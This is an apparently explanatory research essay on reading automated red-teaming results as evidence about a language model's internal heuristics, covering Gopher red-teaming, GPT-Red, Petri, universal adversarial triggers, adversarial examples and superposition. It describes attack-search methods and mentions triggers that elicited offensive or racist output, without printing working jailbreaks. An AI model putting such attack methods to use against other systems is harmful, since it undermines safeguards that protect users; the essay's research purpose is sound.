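# Reading discovered attacks as explanations of a model's internal heuristics

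## What it means to read an attack as an explanation

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before anyone hostile does. Programs now do much of this work on AI models. An automated red-teamer, often itself a language model, searches for inputs on which a target model fails, for instance by insulting a user, leaking private data or obeying an instruction that an outsider hid in a web page. It can find thousands of these inputs, and they often look alike. An attack pattern is a property that many successful attacks on one model share. Such a pattern may be a clue to a heuristic in the model, meaning a learned rule that usually gives the right output but relies on a cue that can mislead. However, the search also affects which attacks are found, so a pattern may reflect the red-teamer more than the model.

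In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. Another instance of Gopher wrote questions for the chatbot, and a smaller classifier scored each reply for offensiveness. Without special training, the question-writer drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded it for drawing such replies raised the rate above 40% in the most aggressive setting. By then, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", typically asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

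An analyst who sees this will probably conclude that the chatbot has a weakness related to invisibility. That conclusion can contain three separate claims, and it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing.

### Three claims in one conclusion

The behavioural claim is that the model fails on inputs with property P. Testing it means comparing how often the model fails on inputs with and without P, preferably on inputs that weren't chosen because they had caused failures. The 78% above is the share of questions that contain the word, not how often those questions succeeded, but it does let us calculate a minimum success rate. Even if every one of the 22% of questions without the word drew an offensive reply, at least 18 of the 40 percentage points would have to come from "invisible" questions, so at least 23% of those succeeded (18 out of 78), against 3.7% for the untrained question-writer.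 The behavioural claim therefore looks sound here, provided one trusts the classifier.

The causal claim is that P makes the model fail. To test it, one makes a counterfactual edit, changing P but nothing else in the input, and measures the failure rate again. A high failure rate on inputs with P is not enough, because P usually occurs with other properties. For example, a question about being invisible is also about what someone would do if they couldn't be caught. When Perez and colleagues grouped the failing questions from their untrained question-writer, an "invisible" question fell in the same cluster as questions about stealing something and escaping, and about a day without rules or consequences. The failures may be caused by the freedom from consequences rather than the word "invisible". If so, developers who trained the chatbot to handle invisibility would fix only one example of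 the problem.

How often a pattern appears is a poor guide to its effect. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker against a fixed target until the most common four-word opening began 80 to 92% of its attacks. Late in that run, attacks with the opening succeeded 60% of the time, while attacks with other openings succeeded 47% of the time. This 13-point difference is much smaller than the opening's frequency would suggest, and Tava does not claim that the opening caused it.

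The mechanistic claim is that an identifiable internal component represents P and drives the failure. Supporting it requires finding a component inside the model that responds to P across varied inputs, changing that component, and seeing the failure appear or disappear. A successful counterfactual edit is not enough, because it shows only that P leads to the bad output by some route, and many internal arrangements would respond to the edit in the same way. The chatbot might contain a component for invisibility, or one for "nobody will find out" that many other phrases also activate, or the effect might be spread too thinly over the network to identify any component.

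Each of these steps needs its own evidence, for a general reason that Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) set out in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which has associations on the bottom rung (does A go with B?), interventions on the middle rung (does changing A change B?), and counterfactuals about single cases on the top rung (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. Counterfactual edits, despite their name, sit on the middle rung when they measure how a failure rate shifts. The ladder also applies separately to inputs and internals, so a careful edit to a prompt is an intervention on the prompt and leaves the model's components unexamined. Overreach seems to be common. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from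 50 interpretability papers, with language models doing most of the labelling, and found that roughly half allow a stronger reading than their method supports.

### How an automated red-teamer works

Most red-teamers have the same parts. A proposer writes candidate attacks, the target responds, a judge decides whether the response counts as a failure, and a search loop uses the verdict to choose what to try next. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) gives the loop as a short algorithm, which starts with a task, an initial attack and a budget of K attempts. The program runs the attack against the target and, if the judge decides it succeeded, returns it and stops. Otherwise, in this design, the target's own session writes a criticism of the attempt, and the proposer uses that criticism and the history of earlier attempts to write the next attack. The search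 ends after K unsuccessful attempts.

Designs differ mainly in how they search. Perez and colleagues' simplest method sampled half a million questions independently. *Value Probes* (2026) traces later designs, from programs that refine one attack repeatedly, to tree searches that branch the refinements and prune the weak ones, to beam search over whole conversations, which keeps a few promising branches at each turn. Reinforcement learning trains the proposer itself. The largest published example is GPT-Red, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI describe in *GPT-Red: Automated Red Teaming via Self-Play at Scale*. It trains against a population of defender models that learn at the same time, and it can test drafts on a defender before submitting a final attack. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, works from written instructions. Researchers describe a scenario,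 an "auditor" model plays it out with the target over many turns, using simulated users and tools, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A pattern in the attacks such a loop finds can come from the target model, but it can also come from the starting examples, the search method, the allowed changes or the judge.

Starting examples determine where the search for attacks begins. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, the question-writer started from a prompt for a list of questions to ask someone, and its bias towards some topics carried into the tests. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) provides a clearer example. Its seed material suggests using another language to disguise a request, and some of the resulting attacks were in other languages, although the training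 did not explicitly aim for them. An analyst who saw only the attacks might have guessed that the target was especially weak at handling those languages. Petri's first pilot started from 111 scenarios, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more. Failures far from any of these scenarios are less likely to appear.

The search method determines how heavily the loop exploits an early success. Perez and colleagues knew that reinforcement learning can collapse onto a single high-scoring question, so they added a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The "invisible" questions dominated at the weakest penalty they tried, so the 78% partly reflects that setting. In early GPT-Red experiments with a single defender, the attacker also often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders helped, and it also provided some evidence that attacks depend partly on the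 target. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks found against one of nine defenders on the other eight, the attacks did not always succeed.

The changes an attack is allowed to make limit what its pattern can look like. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, built two image patches to make the same classifier mistake a bee for a fly. When the search could set the patch's pixels directly, the result had no recognisable objects and looked like high-frequency texture. When it had to work through the internal settings of an image generator, the patch showed coloured circles. Only the second patch suggests a hypothesis that a person could put into words. Text attacks are also limited. For example, GPT-Red is allowed to alter only one tool response, or a small set of unprotected files, so its attacks consist of material that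 arrives by that route.

The judge also affects which attacks the search finds. It may be a language model, a fixed rule or a trained classifier; *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) uses different kinds for different goals. The search will learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly counts as failure. For example, if the offensiveness classifier in the Gopher experiment overrated replies about spying on people, questions about invisibility would look more effective than they are. Failures that the judge misses never enter the pattern. Validity checks also exclude some attacks. GPT-Red's refusal tests reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content or do not resemble a plausible user conversation, so neither kind appears in the results, even if the target is vulnerable to them.

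### Looking inside the model

To move from a causal claim to a mechanistic one, researchers need to describe and alter what happens between input and output. A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer below, so a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where f⁽ˡ⁾ is the computation that layer l performs. The numbers a⁽ˡ⁾ that an input produces are its activations at that layer. They change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

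Most language models have attention heads in their layers. A head lets the computation at one position in the text use information from other positions, such as a name earlier in the sentence. Because heads are separate units, researchers can study what an individual head contributes.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally. The activations at a layer form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a feature often corresponds to a direction in that space. The further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Joshi and colleagues use a definition that assumes less. They call any subspace of the activations a feature and leave it to experiment whether a given one means anything to a person.

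A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. For attack patterns, presence is weak evidence of use. A probe for the word "invisible" would probably succeed in the early layers of almost any language model, whether or not the word affected the reply, because the word is in the input.

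A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns features without being given a list of them in advance. It learns to reconstruct each set of activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. People then name the entries by looking at the texts that activate each one. However, the dictionary is not unique. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one for the same model. Whether an analyst finds a feature matching P may therefore depend on the size of the dictionary.

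Researchers intervene on a model by changing, copying or removing activations while it runs, then checking whether the output changes. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. For example, a sentence might describe Mary giving John a book and then a pencil, so that the correct last word is "John". Researchers run the model again with the names swapped, copy one attention head's activations from that run into the original one, and check whether the answer moves towards "Mary". If it does, the head contributes to the answer under those conditions.

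Of these methods, interventions come closest to providing the evidence the mechanistic claim needs, but they can still mislead, because other heads might have produced the same shift. Lin and Liu describe a study by Makelov and colleagues in which patching the direction that seemed to carry a feature changed the behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. Lin and Liu conclude that "Validation is not identification", meaning that a successful intervention is compatible with more than one account of why it works. None of the ten papers they audited most closely had a section stating the assumptions its causal conclusions required. For red-teaming, the practical worry is that an intervention that restores refusal on the tested prompts may have no effect on a new attack, as Joshi and colleagues note in their worked example on refusal.

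### Universal triggers and the origin of the idea

Some attacks and explanations use the same gradient. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), describes how. Near an input x₀, a model's score for a class is approximately f(x₀) + w · (x − x₀), where the gradient w is how fast the score changes with each part of the input. The largest entries of w explain the score by showing which parts matter most, and an attacker can lower the score fastest by moving the input against w. However, w describes the model's behaviour only near x₀. It also relates only inputs to outputs, which the survey calls feature-level interpretation and distinguishes from the study of a model's components.

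In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short strings of words that would push a model towards a chosen prediction when attached to any input in a dataset. (Eric Wallace later co-led GPT-Red.) They proposed these triggers as a tool for analysis as well as attack, reasoning that a string that works on every input must exploit something general. Their search starts with a filler such as "the the the". It then repeatedly averages the gradient over a batch of inputs and uses a linear approximation to pick replacement words that should make the target prediction more likely.

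The clearest result came from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must predict whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Among pairs where the second sentence did follow, putting "nobody" in front of it made one model label 99.43% as contradictions. Earlier researchers had shown that SNLI contains artefacts, words that occur more often with one label than the others. Wallace and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, log[p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))], which is high when a word and a label occur together more often than by chance. "Nobody" ranked highest for contradiction. They then took high-ranking words straight from the dataset, without searching for an attack, and found that "no", "tv" and "naked" each cut a model's accuracy on the same kind of pair to below 4%.

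Adding the word to otherwise unchanged sentence pairs flips the prediction, which is good evidence for a causal claim. The match with the dataset also suggests where the heuristic may have come from. No one had examined the model's components, so the mechanistic claim remained unresolved.

On SQuAD, where a model must pick out the answer to a question from a paragraph, the triggers were harder to read. They surrounded a planted answer with a few extra words. Some of these words made sense, such as "because", the word most strongly associated with the text around answers to "why" questions. Others were harder to explain, such as "how" in a trigger for "who" questions, since "how" never occurs within four words before a real answer of that type. Triggers assembled from strongly associated words did only slightly better than the planted answer alone. In a separate experiment, the researchers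 cut each question down to its question word, and the original triggers then succeeded 96 to 100% of the time. This suggests that the models were choosing whatever looked like the right type of answer, which reading the triggers alone would not have shown.

Sometimes the obvious reading of an attack was wrong. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the search found a nonsensical prefix after which 63 of 100 samples contained an explicitly racist statement. The prefix ended in a word for a racial group, but that word did not explain the result. On its own, it produced explicit racism in only 2 of 100 samples, and replacing it in the prefix with the names of other groups gave similarly ugly results.

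In the sentiment experiments, limits on the allowed changes affected what even a fairly simple search found. To avoid trivial triggers, Wallace and colleagues banned a list of words that express sentiment, which ruled out those with an obvious connection to the task. The search then found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a model's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. These three words suggest no rule that a person could easily name. Strings like this may exploit real regularities in the training data or defects in the model. Which of these they exploit is part of a longer debate about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong although the right answer has not changed.

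## Theory and small networks whose workings are known

In a small enough model, a researcher can work out from the weights what the best attack looks like, then check whether a search finds it. Nobody can do this yet for a large language model, so small models are the best place to test whether attacks follow a model's internals. The simplest small model also shows how much the attacker's limits can shape the pattern of an attack.

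### One linear model, three attack patterns

Suppose a model takes three numbers x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), computes the score w · x + b, and answers "yes" when the score is above 0. Its weights are w = (3, 1, 0.1), and its score on the current input is 2. To bring the score to 0, an attacker must change the input by some δ with 3δ₁ + δ₂ + 0.1δ₃ = −2. Infinitely many changes satisfy this. The attacker wants the smallest, but there are several ways to measure size.

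The L2 norm is ordinary length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of a given length lowers the score most when it points opposite to w, so δ = −cw for some number c. Putting this into the condition gives c(3² + 1² + 0.1²) = 10.01c = 2, so c is about 0.20.

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input. If no input may move by more than t, the attacker does best by moving all of them by t, which lowers the score by (3 + 1 + 0.1)t = 4.1t. Setting this equal to 2 gives t ≈ 0.49.

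The L1 norm is the total change across all inputs. One unit of change lowers the score by 3 on the first input, by 1 on the second and by 0.1 on the third. The attacker therefore changes only the first input, and needs a change of 2/3 ≈ 0.67.

| Measure of size | Smallest successful change | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (length) | (−0.60, −0.20, −0.02) | The inputs matter in the ratio 30 : 10 : 1 |
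| L∞ (largest single change) | (−0.49, −0.49, −0.49) | All three inputs matter equally |
| L1 (total change) | (−0.67, 0, 0) | Only the first input matters |

The model is the same in each row, and each attack is the best one under its limit. An analyst who saw only the L∞ attacks would probably overrate the third input, which accounts for about 0.05 of the 2 points, while one who saw only the L1 attacks would miss the second input.

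The L2 attack does recover the weights, up to scale, but the result depends on the units of the inputs. If someone recorded the third input in units 100 times larger, its weight would become 10 and the smallest L2 attack would mostly change that input, although the model would give the same answers. The same problem arises with text, even though text has no agreed measure of the size of a change. A red-teamer allowed to replace only one word is roughly in the L1 attacker's position, and its attacks will tend to show one strong cue even if the model uses many weak ones.

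### Attacks that use real patterns in the data

An adversarial example can differ from the original image by too little for a person to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many such attacks exploit patterns that predict the right answer in ordinary images. Researchers had often explained the attacks as accidents of overfitting or high-dimensional geometry.

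"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" uses "feature" for any function f that turns an input into a number, whether or not a model represents it. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that E[y · f(x)] is above zero. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful non-robust feature is one that is useful but not robustly useful.

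An example with two inputs shows how a classifier could come to depend on one of them. Suppose the two classes form bell-shaped clouds centred at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with variance 1 in the first input and 0.01 in the second. The inputs are equally informative, because the second has a tenth of the gap between classes but also a tenth of the spread. The best classifier weights each input by its gap divided by its variance, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 10. An attacker starting from the centre of a class can reach the boundary by moving the first input by 2 or the second by only 0.2. Ilyas and colleagues prove more generally that, for such clouds, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between distance relative to the data's spread and the distance that limits the attacker.

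Their main experiment tested whether real attacks carry useful features. They took an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each training image slightly so that the classifier assigned it to a chosen target class. They then relabeled the image as that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

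With target classes chosen at random, the new network got 63.3% of the ordinary test images right. With a fixed rule that assigned every dog the same wrong class, it got 43.7%. A network trained normally got 95.3%, and guessing would get 10%. The fixed rule is the more demanding test, because the visible content of each image consistently points to a wrong answer. A network that learned only from what people can see would do worse than guessing on the ordinary test. The alterations must therefore have contained something that predicts the target class in real photographs.

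This is good evidence that attacks can reveal what a classifier learned from its data, but it doesn't identify the features. Ilyas and colleagues describe them as incomprehensible to people, and conclude that no explanation of such a model can be both faithful and meaningful to a person. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes a less pessimistic possibility, that non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, even an attack that looks like noise might point to something a person could name. Researchers who try to make image attacks readable hope for the same thing.

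### Attacks that use none

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a different search finds a different kind of attack on the same sort of classifier. The usual search, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the image in the direction that most favours the target class and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds the limit. These changes may add real signs of the target class. An attack meant to get a dog classified as a plane, for example, might make the picture bluer, because photographs of planes often have blue sky.

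To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same task from different random starting points. His search minimised

L(f, x, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true class),

where L is the error of a network's answer relative to the given class, f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the ten others. The image therefore had to fool f while the others still recognised it. A pattern that really indicated the target class would sway the others too, so the search avoided it.

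Both searches almost always succeeded against the original network, but only the ordinary attacks often worked on a newly trained one:

| Search and limit | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's search, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's search, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

He then repeated the mislabelling experiment with the fixed rule. Under the L∞ limit, a network trained on PGD images got 23.7% of ordinary test images right, and one trained on his images got 2.5%. The second network had learned the wrong labels from the visible content, and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time. His attacks contained almost nothing that helped it recognise the real classes.

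In a toy problem, Nakkiran generated images that were nearly all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule can classify these images correctly even after changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels, misclassified images after changes of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels. An analyst looking for a meaningful shortcut in attacks on the first network would not have found one.

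Nakkiran summarized his result by saying that "whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how you find them". Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that every attack uses a useful feature, only that enough do for the problem to persist after the bugs are fixed. The two results are compatible. They matter for attack patterns because the target had both weaknesses throughout, and changing a term in the search determined which one the attack exploited.

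Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure the mixture of data features and network-specific bugs behind attacks. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from different starting points and measured how much the attack changed the copies' average output. They divided this change by the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes. A result near 1 means that the attack changed the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would, so it probably changed features of the data. A result near 0 suggests that the attack exploited a bug in one particular network.

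Small perturbations were more often bugs, while most larger ones used features. When the researchers flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the attacked images slightly, ordinary PGD attacks kept the target label about 95% of the time. Attacks built not to transfer kept it only 4% of the time, and about 86% of those images went back to the correct label. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between the two kinds, and their measure relies on separately trained copies learning much the same features. Still, the check takes little effort. An attack pattern that disappears when someone retrains the model from another starting point is weak evidence about a heuristic the model learned from its training data.

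### Why attacks transfer

The feature view holds that attacks often transfer from one network to another because networks trained on similar images learn similar brittle patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on their mislabelled images. The original attacks succeeded most often on the designs that learned most from those images. Nakkiran's attacks fit the same trend, since they neither transferred nor taught a new network anything useful.

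For linear classifiers there is a proof. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, consider all the linear classifiers that correctly separate the same training points. One of these, the max-margin classifier, keeps its boundary as far as possible from both classes. Its weights have the form w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ and yᵢ are the training points and their labels, no αᵢ is negative, and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Now take any other separating classifier, with weights u and offset a. Since it gets every point right, yᵢ(u · xᵢ + a) is always positive. Therefore

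u · w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(u · xᵢ) = Σ αᵢyᵢ(u · xᵢ + a) > 0.

The a added in the middle step changes nothing, because the αᵢyᵢ sum to zero. So moving a "yes" point against w* lowers the score that every classifier in the set gives it, and moving it far enough changes all their answers to "no". The theorem does not guarantee that the move is too small to notice.

The most natural attack on a linear classifier moves the input straight toward that classifier's boundary. It may not transfer to a second classifier whose boundary lies at a different angle, because the same move can run parallel to that boundary or away from it. Each classifier in the set therefore has one attack direction that it shares with the others and one of its own. Charles and colleagues extend the result to linear classifiers trained on separate samples and to some two-layer networks. Transfer can be one-sided for those networks,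 since a direction that works on them also works on linear classifiers, but the reverse need not hold.

An attack can transfer between classifiers with different internal components, as long as they respond to the same direction in the input. Transfer is therefore evidence about what models have learned in common, but weaker evidence about how they compute it. This distinction matters when jailbreaks transfer between language models.

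### Superposition

Superposition offers an explanation based on how the network stores features. A layer with m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and changing one feature then alters the readings of others, an effect called interference.

To test whether attacks exploit interference, researchers trained small networks on an artificial task. The input consists of k groups of numbers, one group for each class, and the right answer is the class whose numbers have the largest sum. The network must compress the input into a layer of only m dimensions before it scores the classes. Each input number xᵢ has a direction vᵢ in that layer, so the activations are h = Σ xᵢvᵢ. Each class c has a direction w_c, and its score is w_c · h. In the trained networks, the direction along which evidence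 for class c enters the layer is close to w_c.

These directions determine the best attack. To turn class j into class k, the attacker should raise the difference between their scores, (w_k − w_j) · h. Under an L2 limit, the best change to each input number is proportional to

vᵢ · (w_k − w_j).

Input i therefore changes whenever its direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes, even if it is evidence for a third class.

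A hand calculation shows that adding evidence for one class can make the network switch between two others. Suppose the network represents three classes in two dimensions, using the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2 both to write and to read. An input with evidence (0.4, 0.5, 0) gets scores of 0.40, 0.50 and −0.07, so the network correctly picks class 2. Adding 0.1 to the evidence for class 3 changes the scores to about 0.47, 0.43 and 0.03, so the network picks class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence. The formula gives a larger change to the class 3 evidence than to either of the others, in the ratio 1.4 to 1.

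Someone who saw only the inputs might report a strange rule that a little evidence for class 3 counts as evidence for class 1, but this effect is predictable from the three directions. If the third direction were (1, 1)/√2 instead, evidence for class 3 would raise the scores of classes 1 and 2 equally, and the best attack between those two classes would not change the evidence for class 3.

In the trained networks, the attacks that PGD found closely matched those given by the formula. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. It averaged 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about 0.

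This match is less surprising than it looks because the network's layers are linear. The formula is therefore the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat, because most of them are not attacks. When a separate team replicated the experiment and kept only the random changes that flipped the answer, these had similarities of 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 in the three set-ups. PGD's similarity was still much higher, close to 1.00 when the search continued past the first flip.

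The search method also affected the match. In the largest setup, with a smaller attack limit, PGD reached a similarity of 0.97. A method that estimates gradients from trial changes reached 0.79, and one that uses only scores reached 0.55. Most people who red-team language models have no access to gradients, so their attacks may match the model's internals less closely.

Experiments that varied the amount of superposition provide stronger evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, the researchers found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts, because any change that flipped the network's answer also changed the correct answer. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% to 33.5% over the same range of compression. The replication showed the same decline, with somewhat different numbers.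 When the researchers forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

The account also explains when attacks transfer. The researchers trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and varied how the classes occurred together in the data. When classes occurred independently, each network arranged its directions differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes came in pairs, the arrangements were more alike and 33% transferred. When every class tended to occur with its neighbours in a ring, the arrangements were nearly the same and 98% transferred. This adds to the feature view that correlations in the data shape the geometry inside the network, which in turn determines which attacks transfer.

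### Superposition in image classifiers

The next test used vision transformers, image classifiers that divide a picture into patches and process them as a sequence. The researchers added a narrow layer just before the class scores. They then used only the final weights to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than its source and target, which they excluded because the attack's goal determines how those scores change. For an attack that makes the model classify a truck as a car, for example, they might predict that the score for ship would rise and the score for horse would fall. They compared these predictions with the changes they measured in real attacks.

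On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 at 20 dimensions to 0.34 at 100. The correlation at 2 dimensions is probably high partly because a change in two dimensions has few ways to affect ten scores. The narrowest vision transformer also classified poorly, with 58.7% accuracy. However, a ResNet-50, an older and widely used design, still had a correlation of 0.80 when its narrow layer had two dimensions, and it classified 94.5% of images correctly.

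The effect also appeared without an artificial bottleneck. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, can make a network use fewer dimensions than it has. As the researchers increased weight decay, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary, and their results with CIFAR-10 vision transformers show why. Widening the last layer from 2 to 10 dimensions cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12 but raised accuracy under attack only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Interference in the last layer predicted the side effects of attacks well where there was a lot of it, but removing most of it left the network nearly as easy to fool. The remaining weakness could come from superposition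 in earlier layers or from something else.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. Their best evidence comes from small models, where changing the amount of superposition changed robustness and training a model to resist attacks changed its superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* proposes a different cause for image classifiers. Gradient descent learns slowly along directions in which the data vary little. If the directions with more variation can't separate the classes, robustness depends on the ones with less, and a network that hasn't finished learning those remains vulnerable. Nakkiran's mislabelled squares point to another cause. An attack that looks like noise could result from any of these causes,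 so its appearance can't establish that superposition produced it.

### A network whose algorithm is known

The superposition experiments used the way a network stores its features to predict attacks. For networks trained on modular addition, attacks can be predicted from the algorithm the network learns. The task is to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, as on a clock. With p = 31, for instance, 20 + 15 = 35 gives the answer 4.

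Researchers have worked out how trained networks do this, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) states the steps briefly. The first layer represents each number as a set of waves, using a few frequencies k. Later units combine the waves for a and b into waves for a + b. The score for each candidate answer c is then a sum over the frequencies of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

When c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1 and the sum is at its maximum. A single frequency would leave a narrow margin, because with p = 31 the closest wrong answer has a cosine of cos(2π/31), or about 0.98. With several frequencies, a wrong answer whose cosine is close to 1 at one frequency usually has a much lower cosine at another.

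*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* finds the same building blocks across different designs, depths and random starting points, and proves that a network needs only a logarithmic number of frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* supports the account with interventions. It ranked the frequencies by their power in the first-layer weights, measured accuracy after keeping or removing the top few, with randomly chosen frequencies as a control, and found that the networks depended on a small set of frequencies. Few other networks have such a well-supported mechanistic explanation before anyone attacks them.

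*Attacking the Representation Manifold*, a 2026 study, used this knowledge to predict what attacks should look like. At each frequency, a number corresponds to an angle on a circle. An attack on the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for a and b inside it, can shift the angle, so that the network computes with a different number. It can also change the strength of the wave, so that the frequency counts for more or less in the final sum. Both changes should work best at frequencies the network uses, since the rest have little effect on the answer.

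The attacks that PGD found did concentrate on those frequencies. The researchers also built attacks restricted to them, and these were competitive with PGD attacks that had full access to the network. The known frequencies are therefore enough to build an attack about as good as the search can find, which suggests that their match with PGD's attacks was not incidental. The overlap between two networks' frequencies also predicted how well attacks transferred between them, which gives the idea of shared features a precise meaning.

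The same reasoning predicts that adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacks on itself, makes the network more robust by spreading its computation over more frequencies. To change the answer from a + b to a + b + 1, an attacker has to shift the angle at frequency k by 2πk/p, a different amount for each frequency. An attacker plausibly has to coordinate more shifts when the network uses more frequencies.

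### From small networks to large ones

All the successful predictions above used known internals to predict attacks. An analyst of red-teaming results has to infer internals from attacks, which is harder even in the linear network from the superposition experiments. There, the best attack depends only on the combined effect of the layer that writes the features and the layer that reads them. If one stretches or rotates the feature directions between the layers and adjusts the second layer to compensate, the network keeps the same outputs and the same weaknesses. An analyst could not tell the two versions apart from any number of attacks, even though the angles between their features may be quite different.

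Researchers sometimes reason from attacks to internals in larger models. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) collects PGD perturbations that changed a correct answer and uses their spectrum to infer whether image classifiers rely on fine or coarse detail. Researchers can check this kind of inference against a known algorithm in modular addition, but not in a photograph classifier. However, the study got similar results under L∞ and L2 limits, which partly answers the worry raised by the linear example.

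The features in the small experiments were also known in advance. In the artificial task each class was a feature, and in modular addition the frequencies followed from the algorithm. For a language model, someone first has to find the features, perhaps with a sparse autoencoder, and the features it finds depend on its size. Realistic training can also remove the structure that made prediction possible. When the superposition experiments started from a vision transformer pretrained on millions of other images, the model classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, but its class directions were about equally spaced and their order varied at random between runs.

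The attacks also differ. PGD makes many tiny adjustments to pixels or embeddings, and the theory describes the best small step. An automated red-teamer usually has to choose whole words, and its prompts often have to look like something a person might write. It may move far from any starting prompt, in which case the gradient there is little help in predicting where the search will end. A user also can't type a number whose embedding is slightly rotated at one frequency, so even a complete account of a model's weaknesses in its embeddings might not show which of them a sentence can exploit.

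## Grouping failures and describing the groups

Analysts can't read thousands of failures, so they use failure clustering, which groups similar failures and describes each group in words. Each description is a guess about when the model fails and, less directly, about the heuristic responsible. Analysts make more choices in this process than is apparent from the finished list of groups.

### From a pile of failures to a description

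Suppose an office assistant sometimes reveals private data. An analyst first collects the conversations that a judge program marked as leaks. This collection already depends on the judge and on what the red-teamer happened to try.

The analyst then turns each failure into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar texts. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of language models working in teams, compared 700 written descriptions of failures by the words and two-word phrases they contained. Other studies use a neural network trained to place texts with related meanings close together. Neither method uses the target's activations, so two attacks that exploit the same component may end up far apart because they concern different subjects. Attacks on different components may also be grouped together because both mention a deadline.

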